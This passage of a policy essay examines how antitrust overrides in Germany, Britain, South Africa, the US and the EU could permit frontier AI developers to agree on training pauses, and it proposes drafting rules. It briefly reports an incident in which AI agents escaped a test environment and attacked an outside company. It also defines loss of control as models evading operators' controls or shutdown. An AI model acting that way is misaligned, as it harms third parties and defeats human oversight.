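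Bizcommunity's *CompComm seeks historic revocation of Premier–RFG merger approval* calls the application the first of its kind. Schutters (2026), in *Competition Commission kicks Rhodes merger can back at Premier after Tulbagh closure*, reports that Premier could also face a fine of R2.1 billion. No ruling has been found. If the Tribunal revokes the approval, RFG will have to be separated from Premier, which has already absorbed it as a division. A fine would be easier to enforce, but it would not reopen the cannery.

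The case suggests that merging AI developers should have to disclose any plan to close a safety team, drop a testing programme or release a withheld model, including plans they have discussed but not yet adopted. Otherwise officials may approve a merger because of safeguards that managers already expect to remove.

### The dispute over the ownership duty

The Commission's 2024 guidelines treat the ownership ground differently from the other four. The Commission does not object on the jobs ground to a merger that has no effect on jobs, but it considers a lack of effect on ownership a substantial problem, because it believes that companies have a "positive obligation" to spread ownership more widely in every merger. It applies this view even to two foreign companies whose merger must be notified in South Africa.

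A company that does not widen ownership has to offer a remedy, normally shares for workers or for historically disadvantaged investors. If that is not possible, the Commission may accept an equally important benefit on another public-interest ground. The benefit must be measurable, and the company must accept it as a binding condition.

The Commission has serious reasons for its view. The Act's preamble says that the economy must be open to greater ownership by more South Africans, and the new ground refers to "the promotion" of wider ownership, which suggests that preventing a loss of such ownership is not enough. An official explanation of the amendments said that companies should address ownership proactively. The Commission also relies on *Mediclinic*, a 2021 hospital merger case in which the Constitutional Court told the competition authorities always to keep in mind the Act's aim of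 opening the economy to people whom apartheid had excluded. If officials only prevented losses, they would leave the pattern of ownership that apartheid created largely in place.

Steyn, a competition lawyer, answers that the Act contains no such duty. The Act requires officials to consider a merger's effect on five grounds, and he sees no reason to demand a remedy on one of them when the merger has done no harm. He also objects that companies cannot predict when the Commission will demand one. The guidelines do not bind the Commission, the Tribunal or the courts, but anyone applying the public-interest grounds must take the guidelines into account.

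Steyn's reading fits the Act's wording better. Parliament put ownership in a list of effects that officials must consider, rather than requiring every merger to widen it. The Competition Appeal Court also supported his reading in the Vodacom case when it said that officials should assess the relevant grounds one by one and then look at their combined effect. A merger that does nothing for ownership could still easily pass that test if it had other benefits. But the court was not deciding whether mergers have a duty to widen ownership, and no ruling that settles the question has been found.

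The Commission has made exceptions. In a merger involving the kidney-care business Vantive, neither company had a subsidiary, office or factory in South Africa. The Commission first asked for an ownership remedy or something equally weighty, then accepted the companies' argument that their connection with the country was too slight. The Tribunal approved the merger without an ownership condition. In *The Competition Commission's Evolving Focus on Its Transformation Mandate*, Cleland (2026) describes two other decisions as signs of a pragmatic approach, but also writes that the Commission routinely requires ownership deals or worker share schemes.

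Steyn and Cleland work for law firms that advise merging companies, so they have an interest in lighter conditions, but they are right that uncertainty harms merging companies. A company that thinks the Commission has misread the Act can fight the case before the Tribunal, but it may lose the deal while it waits. Many companies would rather give workers 5% of the shares. The guidelines can therefore work much like a binding rule for companies in a hurry, even though no court has approved the Commission's reading.

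Anyone drafting a safety ground for AI mergers will have to make the same choice in the statute. If officials may only prevent a merger from increasing danger, they cannot ask for anything when two careless developers merge and are no more careless than before. If every merger must improve safety, even a harmless purchase of a payroll-software company will require negotiating over model testing. A duty to improve safety could reasonably apply only to frontier developers, where the danger justifies the extra work.

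## Overrides that cover agreements between rivals

Merger powers do not cover a pacing agreement, but Britain, South Africa and the United States have separate powers to lift the ban on restrictive agreements for a public purpose. Germany had a similar power until 2005. Governments have used these powers mostly to keep goods moving in an emergency, and only rarely to let companies hold something back. None of these powers overrides Article 101 of the EU Treaty, which would still apply to almost any pause by frontier developers.

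### Cartels authorised by a German minister

Section 8 of the German Competition Act let the economics minister exempt an agreement in exceptional cases where restricting competition was necessary for overriding reasons of both the economy as a whole and the common good. A merger, by contrast, can qualify under Section 42 on either of that section's two grounds. When most companies in an industry were in immediate danger of going under, the minister could exempt an agreement only in especially serious cases, and only if it was suited to averting the danger and no other measure would work in time.

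The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Sechsten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (1998), a bill to reform the act, sets out the procedure for getting an exemption. Companies applied before they acted and, unlike merging companies, did not need a prohibition first. They had to attach the views of the German producers and customers affected, if they could get them. The exemption had to have a time limit, normally no more than five years, and an official gazette published both the application and the result. An extension required each company to consent again in writing during the exemption's last three months.

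The minister could revoke the exemption if circumstances had changed materially. If the companies had lied, broken a condition or abused the exemption, he could also revoke it retroactively, leaving them liable for what they had already done. Retroactive revocation is a stronger threat than splitting up a merged company years later.

Budzinski and Stöhr (2020), in *Ministererlaubnis für Kartellfälle*, count only four uses.

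| Agreement | What the companies agreed | Reason given | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour mills | Quotas, prices, rebates and limits on capacity | The industry had too many mills | Its time limit ran out in 1971 |
| Heavy fuel oil, 1959 | To base German prices on the world price | Coal was vital to the economy and sold badly in 1958 | It broke up within a year because the members' interests differed |
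| Cigarettes, 1971 | To reduce or stop television advertising | Public health | A law banned tobacco advertising on radio and television in 1975 |
| Drug samples, 1981 | To limit the free samples they gave out | Safe medicines and lower health costs | A law regulated samples from 1986 |

The cigarette agreement most resembles a pacing agreement. A tobacco company that stopped advertising on its own could expect to lose smokers to its rivals, much as a developer that pauses on its own can expect to lose customers. Budzinski and Stöhr accept that this was the only one of the four agreements where restricting competition might have helped achieve the aim. But they suspect that the companies wanted to prevent a legal ban, and they argue that parliament should have passed the ban straight away.

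A ban on cigarette advertising was the better permanent answer, but parliament took four years to pass one. The agreement meant fewer advertisements in the meantime, which may have been worth having unless the agreement was the reason parliament took so long. The dates alone don't show whether it was.

The other three agreements look worse. Free samples put slight pressure on high drug prices, so the drug companies probably gained from limiting them. The mills and the coal industry suffered from changes in demand and technology that no agreement between companies could reverse. Budzinski and Stöhr judge the cartels' record even more disappointing than that of the authorised mergers, though they say the evidence on it is thinner.

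### Abolition in 2005 and the case for a return

The seventh amendment to the Competition Act abolished Section 8 in 2005, along with a list of narrower exemptions, and replaced them with a general exemption modelled on Article 101(3). The government argued that EU law took priority over Section 8 for any agreement with cross-border effects. It said it could hardly imagine an overriding public interest in a cartel whose effects were only local or regional. It added that ministers had used Section 8 only four times, most recently in 1984, when they extended the agreement on drug samples.

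The last argument is weak. Budzinski and Stöhr point out that German lawmakers have cited rare use as proof both that the cartel power was irrelevant and that the merger power is harmless.

They think an authorised cartel usually does less damage than an authorised merger, and that even the Greifswald and Wolgast hospitals, the clearest success among the mergers, could have reached their goal by cooperating instead. An authorised cartel ends on a fixed date, and it can cover a single matter while the companies go on competing over everything else. If it fails, the authorities can let it lapse.

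A cartel may also be more harmful than a merger. It tends to include most of the market, while a merger rarely involves more than two companies. Companies that meet to agree on one thing may find it easier to stop competing on others without saying so. A decision-maker may also approve a temporary cartel too readily because it seems a small step, and the old Section 8 did not even require an opinion from the Monopolies Commission.

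Budzinski and Stöhr would therefore bring the power back only in a much stricter form. A court would decide, and the companies would have to prove the same four things that the economists ask of merging companies. The exemption would expire, include a check on its results, and replace Germany's merger power. Without these safeguards, they would rather Germany had neither power.

The argument about reversibility largely holds for AI, because developers can resume training after a pause. But a pause can have lasting effects, since a developer that never signed the agreement may have taken the lead by the time the pause ends.

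### British exclusion orders

Britain's Competition Act 1998 bans restrictive agreements under its Chapter I prohibition. Paragraph 7 of Schedule 3 allows a minister to exclude an agreement, or a class of agreements, from the ban if satisfied that there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The minister's order can apply to the past as well as the future. It takes effect without a vote in Parliament, but either House can annul it afterwards.

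Unlike the merger provisions, paragraph 7 has no list of public-interest grounds. A minister who believed a pause would reduce a serious danger could therefore use paragraph 7 without persuading Parliament to add AI risk to the law.

Ministers first used the power for defence. Orders in 2006, 2007 and 2008 covered the maintenance of surface warships, complex weapons such as missiles, and nuclear submarines. The Ministry of Defence was almost the only British customer for this work, and it wanted its few suppliers to plan together instead of each keeping up facilities without enough work to fill them. Because the ministry had asked for the cooperation, there was little danger of the suppliers using it to exploit their customer.

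In a serious disruption to fuel supply, a standby order made in 2012 lets oil companies and their distributors share information and decide together where fuel should go first. The government activated these arrangements in September 2021, when a shortage of lorry drivers and a rush to fill up left many petrol stations empty. Because the order already existed, ministers did not have to write one during the disruption.

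The Covid-19 orders show how quickly the government can use the power. In March 2020 it excluded certain agreements between grocery businesses, between health providers and between Isle of Wight ferry companies. An order on dairy products followed in the spring. For example, supermarkets could agree to limit how much each shopper bought or to lend one another staff and delivery vans, but they could not share information about their costs or prices.

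The groceries order took effect at the end of March but also covered agreements made since 1 March. The companies had to notify the minister within 14 days of making an agreement, and the government kept a public register. The exclusion lasted for a "disruption period", which the minister could end by publishing a notice.

This procedure is quick, but the law does not require the minister to get an expert body's opinion or hear from competitors before the order takes effect. Anyone who objects can ask a court for judicial review, but the phrase "exceptional and compelling" leaves the minister considerable discretion. This is probably acceptable for a flour shortage that lasts a few weeks. A pause in AI development could affect the fate of whole companies, and those left out of it would have a stronger claim to be heard first.

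### South African exemptions

In South Africa, companies can apply to the Competition Commission under Section 10 of the Competition Act to exempt an agreement. They have to show that it contributes to one of several listed aims:

- exports
- small businesses and firms that historically disadvantaged people own or control
- stopping the decline of an industry
- the economic stability of an industry that the minister has designated
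- gains in efficiency that promote jobs or industrial growth

The Commission publishes the application and invites comments before it decides. It sets a time limit, and anyone with a substantial financial interest can appeal to the Competition Tribunal. As in the merger rules, safety is not on the list. AI developers might ask the minister to designate their industry and then argue that a disaster would destabilise it, but that argument would be about protecting the industry rather than the public.

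The minister of trade, industry and competition has a broader power to exempt whole categories of agreements. After consulting the Commission, he can do this by regulation to serve the purposes of the act, which include the social and economic welfare of South Africans. Unlike in merger cases, he makes the decision himself.

He used this power for healthcare on 19 March 2020, four days after the government declared Covid-19 a national disaster. Hospitals, laboratories and medical suppliers could coordinate, for instance by moving patients to hospitals with free beds. They could do so only to respond to the pandemic and at the health department's request, and they needed a minister's permission to discuss prices. The exemption was to last no longer than the declared disaster.

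The health department's role is a useful safeguard. A hospital group could not decide on its own that the pandemic justified a deal with its rivals, because a public body had to request the cooperation. An AI exemption could give the same role to a safety institute, provided the institute had enough staff to understand what it was requesting.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

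Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act protects companies that act under a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. The companies cannot start the process by themselves. It runs in four steps:

1. A senior official finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes, and gets the attorney general's approval to consult companies.
2. The government announces meetings and holds them in public, unless it has grounds to close them, for example to protect classified information.
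3. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general consults the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
4. The companies carry out the agreement while the antitrust agencies monitor it.

A company sued under antitrust law has a defence if it followed these rules and stayed within the agreement. The company must prove that it did, and it loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

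During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sponsored an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. The president gave the necessary authority to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, in late March 2020. FEMA held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. It provided only a framework. The first detailed plan, which covered masks and other protective equipment, followed in December.

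That was too slow for the first wave. In early April, the Justice Department had used a faster route, an expedited business review letter, to tell five medical distributors that it did not intend to challenge their work with the government on protective equipment. The letter gave them less protection than the later agreement, but it came when hospitals were running short.

The act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a pause on models that could help someone shut down the power grid might well qualify. But the well-known agreements under the act secure supplies, such as medical equipment and ships for the armed forces, so a court might ask whether Congress meant the section to cover an agreement to produce less.

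Section 708 puts far more of the scrutiny before the agreement than the Banks–Schiff bill, which would let developers begin a pause as soon as they sent the Justice Department a secret notice. The bill would be much more useful to developers that need to stop a training run within days, but their smaller rivals would have more reason to trust Section 708.

### Article 101(3) of the EU Treaty

Article 101(3) lifts the EU ban from an agreement that meets four conditions:

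1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
3. It does not restrict the companies more than the benefit requires.
4. It does not let them eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The benefits mostly have to appear in the market itself, so this is not quite an override. Companies don't need approval for the agreement. They judge for themselves whether it qualifies, but must prove all four points if an authority or a plaintiff challenges them. The European Commission can formally declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement if the EU's public interest requires it, but it appears never to have done so.

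*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), by a competition lawyer and a researcher on catastrophic risk, is the most detailed study of how competition law would treat cooperation between AI developers. It examines fourteen forms of cooperation, none of which is a general pause. The closest is the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and assist it.

They warn that companies can break Article 101 as soon as they reach an understanding, even if they never act on it. A public announcement can be enough if it reduces rivals' uncertainty about what a company will do next. Developers that took turns publicly promising to pause if the others did would therefore risk breaking Article 101, even without a signed agreement.

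EU law also treats some agreements as restrictions "by object", which means the authority does not have to show any actual effect on the market. These include limits on output and payments to a competitor to delay a product. Companies can in theory still rely on Article 101(3), but they rarely succeed. A pause would probably count as a restriction by object, so it would be harder to defend than the research cooperation that Hua and Belfield mainly consider.

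Each of the four conditions raises a difficulty. To meet the first, developers would need evidence that the agreement makes AI safer. Competition lawyers usually assume that a race produces better products, including safer ones, so the developers would have to prove that this race makes AI less safe. Hua and Belfield suggest relying partly on ordinary savings, such as those from combining different research skills, because these are easier to measure. That may help a joint laboratory, but a pause produces almost no savings that a customer would notice.

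To judge whether the agreement is necessary, an authority could ask why closer monitoring or outside audits would not achieve as much. Developers would have to point to a danger that tests cannot yet detect or safeguards cannot yet contain.

The fair-share condition requires that the product's users be no worse off overall, after accounting for any higher prices or delays. Read strictly, this leaves out the bystanders who have the most to gain from a pause. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, benefits to a wider group can count if the affected customers largely belong to it, as when drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. Developers could make a similar argument about preventing a catastrophe because so many Europeans use AI models, but they would still have to show that the users' benefits made up for their losses.

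Britain has gone further on climate change. The Competition and Markets Authority's 2023 guidance on environmental agreements lets companies justify an agreement by counting its climate benefits to all UK consumers, whether or not they buy the product. The guidance shows that an authority can count benefits to people who don't buy the product for one named danger without doing so for every good cause.

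The condition on remaining competition creates what Hua and Belfield call a "catch-22". An agreement that leaves out strong developers is more likely to be lawful but does less to slow the race, while one that every serious developer joins may work but eliminates competition. They propose slowing the race substantially while leaving some viable competitors, which they expect to happen anyway because some companies will refuse to join. This is a problem for a pause, because the developers left outside would be free to build the system that the others had stopped building.

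They also advise companies to cooperate early, before any participant is close to finishing a rival product, and to move staff to safety research rather than shut projects down. They are much less worried about an agreement to give away exceptionally large profits, because the companies would keep selling. As they describe it, the law therefore most restricts cooperation that directly slows the race.

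### Why national permission is not enough

If Germany revived Section 8 and the minister authorised a six-month pause, Article 101 would still apply as long as the pause could affect trade between EU countries. Under EU rules in force since 2004, national authorities and courts that apply national competition law to such an agreement must also apply Article 101, and a more lenient national law cannot permit what Article 101 forbids. Otherwise, each government could license its own companies' cartels at the expense of customers in other member states.

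In a 2003 case about a consortium of match manufacturers created by Italian law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national competition authority must set aside a law that requires or encourages companies to break Article 101. Companies could escape penalties for past conduct if the law had left them no choice. A ministerial authorisation would not give AI developers that protection, because it would allow them to pause but not require them to.

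British or American permission does not exempt an agreement from EU competition law. According to Hua and Belfield, the European Commission can act against companies based anywhere if their conduct has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU. It can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and order them to stop. An agreement that breaches EU competition law is also void, so a developer could not enforce a pause against another developer that broke it. Even if the Commission chose not to act, a customer or rival could sue in a national court.

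A rule made by the EU itself could solve the problem, and farming provides an example. Since December 2021, farmers and the companies they supply have been able to agree on environmental or animal welfare standards that go beyond the legal minimum, even if the agreement restricts competition, as long as the restriction is indispensable to the standard. EU lawmakers could do this because the Treaty lets them decide how far the competition rules apply to agriculture, but it gives them no such freedom for AI. They could pass a law requiring developers to pause, but a law that only allowed developers to agree on a pause would have to fit within Article 101(3).

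### The car makers who agreed to clean less

The car-emissions cartel shows why the EU is suspicious of rivals who cooperate on a public good. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Car makers can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. A larger tank lets a car inject more AdBlue between refills and so remove more nitrogen oxides, but it takes up space and costs money.

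Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to develop this technology. Much of their work was useful. For instance, they agreed on a standard filler neck so that drivers could refill any car with the same nozzle, and the European Commission did not object. But between 2009 and 2014 they also agreed on the size of the tanks and exchanged information on how much AdBlue the cars would use. Each company then knew that the others would not clean exhaust gases better than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so.

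In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler also admitted taking part but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The case was the first in which the Commission punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing.

AI developers could slip in the same way. Three of them might agree to test every model for at least four weeks. If they also come to understand that nobody will test for longer, the minimum becomes a maximum, and a company that had planned ten weeks has a reason to stop at four. The engineers involved might barely notice the change. Hua and Belfield give a similar warning, citing washing powder makers whose cooperation on an environmental goal turned into a cartel.

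Budzinski and Stöhr explain why this can happen even without an explicit promise to do no more. They discuss a plan by Dutch chicken farmers to agree on better conditions for their birds. The Dutch competition authority found that the plan would mainly have moved money from consumers to producers. Budzinski and Stöhr argue that if such an agreement also ends price competition, farmers have no reason to exceed the common standard, and shoppers who would pay for something better can no longer find it. They propose that the state set the minimum and let farmers compete above it.

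The car case also counts against a pause itself. The Commission condemned the companies for agreeing to limit technical development, which is what a pause does. The developers could reply that a pause would hold back a technology that endangered people, whereas the car makers held back one that protected them. That difference is important, but the developers would still have to prove it under Article 101's four conditions.

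### The powers compared

The fastest powers were quick partly because they involved no outside scrutiny. The pandemic made that easier to accept because everyone could see the emergency and companies had little to gain from inventing one. AI developers that ask for a pause, by contrast, may be the only people who have seen the dangerous model.

| Provision | Who decides | Ground | Speed | Duration | Publicity |
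|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Section 8 (until 2005) | Economics minister | Overriding reasons of the economy and the common good | Companies had to wait for a final decision | Normally five years at most | Gazette published applications and exemptions |
| UK, Schedule 3, paragraph 7 | Minister | Exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy | Days or weeks, and can cover the past | Set by the order | Published order; a public register for groceries in 2020 |
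| South Africa, Section 10 application | Competition Commission | Listed economic aims | Slower, because others may comment | Set by the Commission | Published application and decision |
| South Africa, block exemption | Trade minister, after consulting the Commission | Purposes of the Competition Act | Four days in March 2020 | Set by the regulations | Published regulations |
| US, Section 708 | Sponsoring official and attorney general | National defence | Almost five months in 2020 | Up to five years, renewable | Published agreement; meetings normally open |
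| EU, Article 101(3) | The companies, then an authority or court if someone objects | The four conditions | Immediate but uncertain | While the conditions hold | None required |

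## How to write an override for AI risk

The national records support a narrow override for AI risk. It should let developers agree to hold models back for a limited time because of a listed danger, after a competition authority and a technical body have reported. The records give much less support to a power to permit mergers.

Cross-country studies are only partly useful for drafting an override because the OECD's comparison and the *Antitrust Bulletin* article both deal with mergers, where companies usually have to wait for clearance. By contrast, an AI danger may emerge within days, and the developers asking for permission may hold nearly all the evidence about it.

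### Whether to write a clause at all

Governments weigh national security against competition even where no statute sets out how to do it. *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (O'Keefe, 2020) collects twelve American antitrust cases in which security influenced the outcome. O'Keefe, who worked on policy at OpenAI, found that presidents played an important role in settling conflicts between the two goals, and that economic arguments had gained weight over time. He cautions that twelve cases support only uncertain conclusions and that the most sensitive decisions may have left no accessible record.

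The United Fruit case shows why an informal approach is risky. The US government sued the United Fruit Company, which grew bananas in Guatemala, for economic reasons, then suspended the case for foreign policy reasons. It resumed the case when it wanted to appear unfriendly to the company. A statutory procedure can make ministers give reasons that others can check, though it cannot keep politics out of such decisions.

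American courts have sometimes stopped defence mergers despite a security argument. *National Security and Competition* (2024) cites a 1989 case in which a court temporarily blocked a merger by Imo Industries, although it found the merger could serve a strong national defence. In 1992 another court held that security concerns did not outweigh the public interest in stopping a deal by Alliant Techsystems, an ammunition maker. AI developers with a good safety argument might fare no better unless Congress told courts to give that argument weight.

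Critics can fairly ask why a legislature should not pass a binding safety law instead. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes that companies write enforceable standards under a regulator's supervision, as American stockbrokers and electricity companies already do through industry bodies. But the proposal assumes that cooperation on safety will not affect output, so it would not cover a pause in AI development.

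Binding laws have been slow to arrive. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In November, House Democrat Lori Trahan outlined changes to the FRONTIER Act. The revised bill would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), but the full text had not yet been released.

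A legislature should treat the override as a stopgap, because it would be of little use if a law let officials stop dangerous training across the industry. An agreement could delay a law, as the German cigarette agreement may have done, so the minister should have to tell parliament soon after permitting the first agreement whether a law should replace it.

### The conduct it covers

An override can permit agreements, permit mergers, block mergers, or do several of these. Agreements to delay training or release are the best candidates for permission, because developers can resume work if permitting them turns out to be a mistake. Permitting mergers is riskier, because the German results were poor and two laboratories are hard to separate once they have shared their methods.

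Blocking a dangerous buyer is a different task. An investment-screening law is better suited to it if, like the British one, it covers domestic buyers and companies with small turnovers. A country without such a law needs a separate blocking power with its own procedure.

The wording of the permission needs care. Representative Latta of Ohio offered a similar text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), in June 2026, before Senators Banks and Schiff introduced their bill in July. The two versions differ in ways that matter to anyone drafting a clause.

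| Point | House amendment, June | Senate bill, July |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Coordinating a delay or agreeing on one |
| Who receives the notice | The attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| How officials can defeat the exemption | They determine that the developers lack good faith or are unreasonably harming competition | They ask a court for an order, and either the developers cannot prove their purpose or officials show that the delay is likely to increase the listed risks |
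| AI that improves itself | Counts if it creates a "reasonable" risk of certain other listed dangers | Counts only if the risk is "substantial" |
| Disruption of infrastructure | Counts if it would significantly affect "national economic security", among other things | Economic security no longer counts |

The June text was arguably unclear about whether it protected an agreement to stop training or only the discussions leading up to it. The July text removes that doubt and also ends officials' power to withdraw the exemption because of harm to competition. Developers gain certainty from these changes, but their customers lose a safeguard. A better clause would protect the agreement itself and require someone to weigh the harm to competition before the exemption takes effect.

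Official summaries can make such a clause sound narrower than it is. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) describes the bill as covering limits on "the deployment of high-risk AI models". The text of the U.S. Senate bill also covers limits on training, testing and evaluation, and does not require a model to be high-risk. There can be good reasons to limit a test. In July 2026, according to Holland & Knight, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test. But a clause that protects agreements to limit testing should specify which tests those agreements may limit.

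The clause also needs a list of things it never permits. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, says agency guidance on AI cooperation should not protect bare agreements on price, output, wages or customers, or rules that shut competitors out without a technical reason (Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission*). An override for pauses has to allow limits on output, but it can keep the rest of his list. The ban on wage agreements could matter because developers with idle training teams might be tempted to agree not to hire one another's engineers.

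### Smaller developers

PYMNTS reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Their concern is reasonable, because if all the leading developers stop training, each can still sell its existing models, and customers have less reason to switch when nothing better is coming out.

Drafters can reduce this problem by writing the clause to favor agreements that limit capability over those that stop everyone's work. For example, the leaders might agree not to train a model beyond a certain score on a test of cyberattack skills. A smaller developer whose models scored well below the limit could keep improving them while the leaders waited. However, developers may not know a model's score until much of its training is done, so the limit would have to include a margin for error.

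Any developer should be able to join the agreement on the same terms, and joining should be voluntary. The signatories must not press cloud companies or chipmakers to refuse business to developers that stay out. An outsider might then build what the signatories have stopped building, but private companies should not have the power to prevent this by boycott. A government that wants to prevent it should pass a law.

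An override that defines "frontier developer" too broadly would cover companies that pose little danger. California's AI law offers a starting point for the definition. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks. These figures will need regular revision as training methods become more efficient.

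### The dangers that count

Open wording such as Germany's "overriding public interest" lets a minister respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but it also let German ministers accept doubtful arguments about gas supplies and bearings. A closed definition is better for AI, because developers could otherwise present almost any shared interest as safety, from protecting jobs to keeping up with China.

Closed lists tend to grow, as the British and South African ones did. A sceptic could reasonably predict that a list of AI risks would start with biological weapons and later expand to include misinformation and lost jobs.

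Two rules would slow this growth. Only an Act of parliament should be able to add a ground for permission, and a new ground should not apply to agreements that companies have already submitted. A government might then have to wait for parliament in an emergency. That seems acceptable if the original list covers the main catastrophes, since the government would still have its ordinary emergency powers.

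The list should also set a minimum scale of harm. California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The exact cutoff is arbitrary, but it would stop developers from using a few offensive chatbot replies to justify a pause.

Loss of control is harder to define than a weapon. The U.S. Senate bill covers AI that could substantially reduce a developer's ability to oversee it, restrict access to it or shut it down. Developers that sell access to their models might argue that this definition covers an agreement never to publish model weights, because nobody can shut down a model that anyone can download. Some safety researchers would welcome such an agreement, but it would also remove a cheap alternative to the developers' own products. A narrower definition would require signs that the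 model itself acts against its operators' instructions or evades their controls.

### The competition finding

German and British ministers have to accept the authority's findings on competition before they weigh anything else. An AI override should copy this rule. The Banks–Schiff bill requires no finding on competition, so neither the public nor the developers' customers would learn how much a pause was likely to harm them.

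The authority could report its finding within three weeks, whereas a full German merger review can take five months. The finding would cover which companies compete at the frontier, what products the agreement would delay and who would lose from the delay. Its estimate would be rough, but it would still make it harder for a minister to pretend that no one would lose from a pause. The authority should publish the finding with as few redactions as possible, and early enough for outsiders to comment, which did not happen in the HBOS case.

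A competition authority should consider some security arguments when it assesses competition. An OECD study examines whether national security changes the facts that the authority must assess, without treating security as a separate goal. Suppose an army can't use a cheap AI model because the developer stores data in a hostile country. That model does little to hold down the price the army pays for other models, and the authority should take this into account. The minister should separately weigh the lives that a pause might save among people who aren't customers.

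Competition can also help security. In a 1981 case about a takeover bid for the aircraft maker Grumman, the court noted that less competition might affect the price and quality of weapons sold to the US Navy. An authority should likewise ask whether competition is making AI developers safer, for instance because banks choose the model that resists attackers best. It should tell the minister if a pause would weaken that effect.

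### Who decides

No single decision-maker is clearly best. A court is hard to lobby but poorly placed to decide how much competition to give up for safety. South Africa's Competition Tribunal examined Vodacom's promises more carefully than most ministers would have, but such a tribunal knows little about biological weapons. A safety regulator understands the danger better but may give too little weight to the harm from reduced competition, because people will blame it for a disaster but not for high chatbot prices.

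That leaves the minister, who answers to parliament and can weigh different kinds of public benefit. The German record, especially the Ruhrgas case, gives good reason to be suspicious of ministerial decisions. Political views on AI can also change quickly. According to Lau and colleagues, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September 2026 and signed a safety accord with leading AI executives later that month.

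A minister should therefore decide only within limits that other bodies set. She should have to accept the finding on competition, and she should be able to permit an agreement only if the technical body finds credible evidence of the danger. She could still refuse permission if the pause cost too much. In Germany, by contrast, the minister may disregard the experts' opinion if she explains why.

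The law should also address lobbying directly. The minister should have to publish every contact with the applicants within a few days, a rule that would have exposed Sigmar Gabriel's private talks with Edeka and Tengelmann. The law should bar her and her senior officials from working for the applicants for several years after leaving office. It could also require a second official to approve the agreement, as the US attorney general must under the Defense Production Act. A determined minister could still favour a company, but these rules would give her critics evidence to take to court.

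### The technical opinion

A government AI security institute could do part of what the Monopolies Commission does in Germany. It could test the model, check the developers' results and say whether the danger was credible. It could also judge whether a delay would give the developers time to do something useful, such as removing a dangerous capability. A minister's general advisers and most economists could not do this work.

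The institute would be a weaker check than the Monopolies Commission if it remained an ordinary part of government, because its staff might find it awkward to contradict the minister in charge. The German government proposes the commission's five members, but the law makes them independent and bars members of the government and representatives of business associations from serving. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department. Trahan's outline would place a new Office of AI Security within the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

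The law should bar the minister from dismissing the institute's director for an unwelcome opinion, and give the institute its own right to examine models and training records. If the institute depends on voluntary access, developers can show it only the evidence that helps their case. The institute should also declare which of its staff recently worked for the applicants. Excluding them all might leave nobody to do the work, because few people understand frontier models.

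The institute should not weigh the danger against the harm to competition. The Monopolies Commission weighs the two, but some of its members have economic expertise. Evaluators whose job is to look for ways a model could kill people may come to think that reducing the danger justifies any harm to competition. The institute should state its uncertainty and publish dissenting views, like the one in the Ruhrgas case.

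### What the developers must prove

Whether the Banks–Schiff bill applies depends mainly on the developers' purpose. The bill defines a risk as a "potential" for harm and sets no minimum likelihood. Developers also don't have to show that a less restrictive measure would fail, although Article 101(3) and the Defense Production Act both set such a test.

An AI clause should require the same proof of necessity. The developers would have to explain why stronger safeguards, a slower release or one company acting alone would not be enough. For example, if only one company has the dangerous model, it can usually withhold the model without anyone's permission.

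Likelihood is more difficult, because a small chance of a very large disaster can justify a costly precaution. Suppose the best estimate is that a model has a 1% chance of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. A delay that leaves time for safeguards would cut the chance to 0.4%. The expected saving is the reduction in the chance multiplied by the number of deaths:

(0.01 − 0.004) × 10,000 = 60 lives

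If a developer outside the agreement will probably release a similar model anyway, most of that saving disappears.

The same arithmetic can justify almost anything. Someone who claims that a billion lives are at stake can show an expected saving of 100 lives by claiming to reduce the risk by one in ten million, a change too small for anyone to measure. The clause should therefore require credible evidence of the danger, such as a failed test or an incident, before the size of the possible disaster counts. It should not require proof that a disaster is more likely than not, because that would rule out most sensible precautions.

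However, the developers should have to show that the agreement will probably reduce the danger overall. The Banks–Schiff bill instead leaves the attorney general to show the opposite. Developers know their own plans and can often guess at their rivals', so they can more easily provide the evidence. They should address the obvious ways a pause could fail, such as a careless competitor taking the lead or a rush to release everything when the pause ends.

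### Conditions that someone can check

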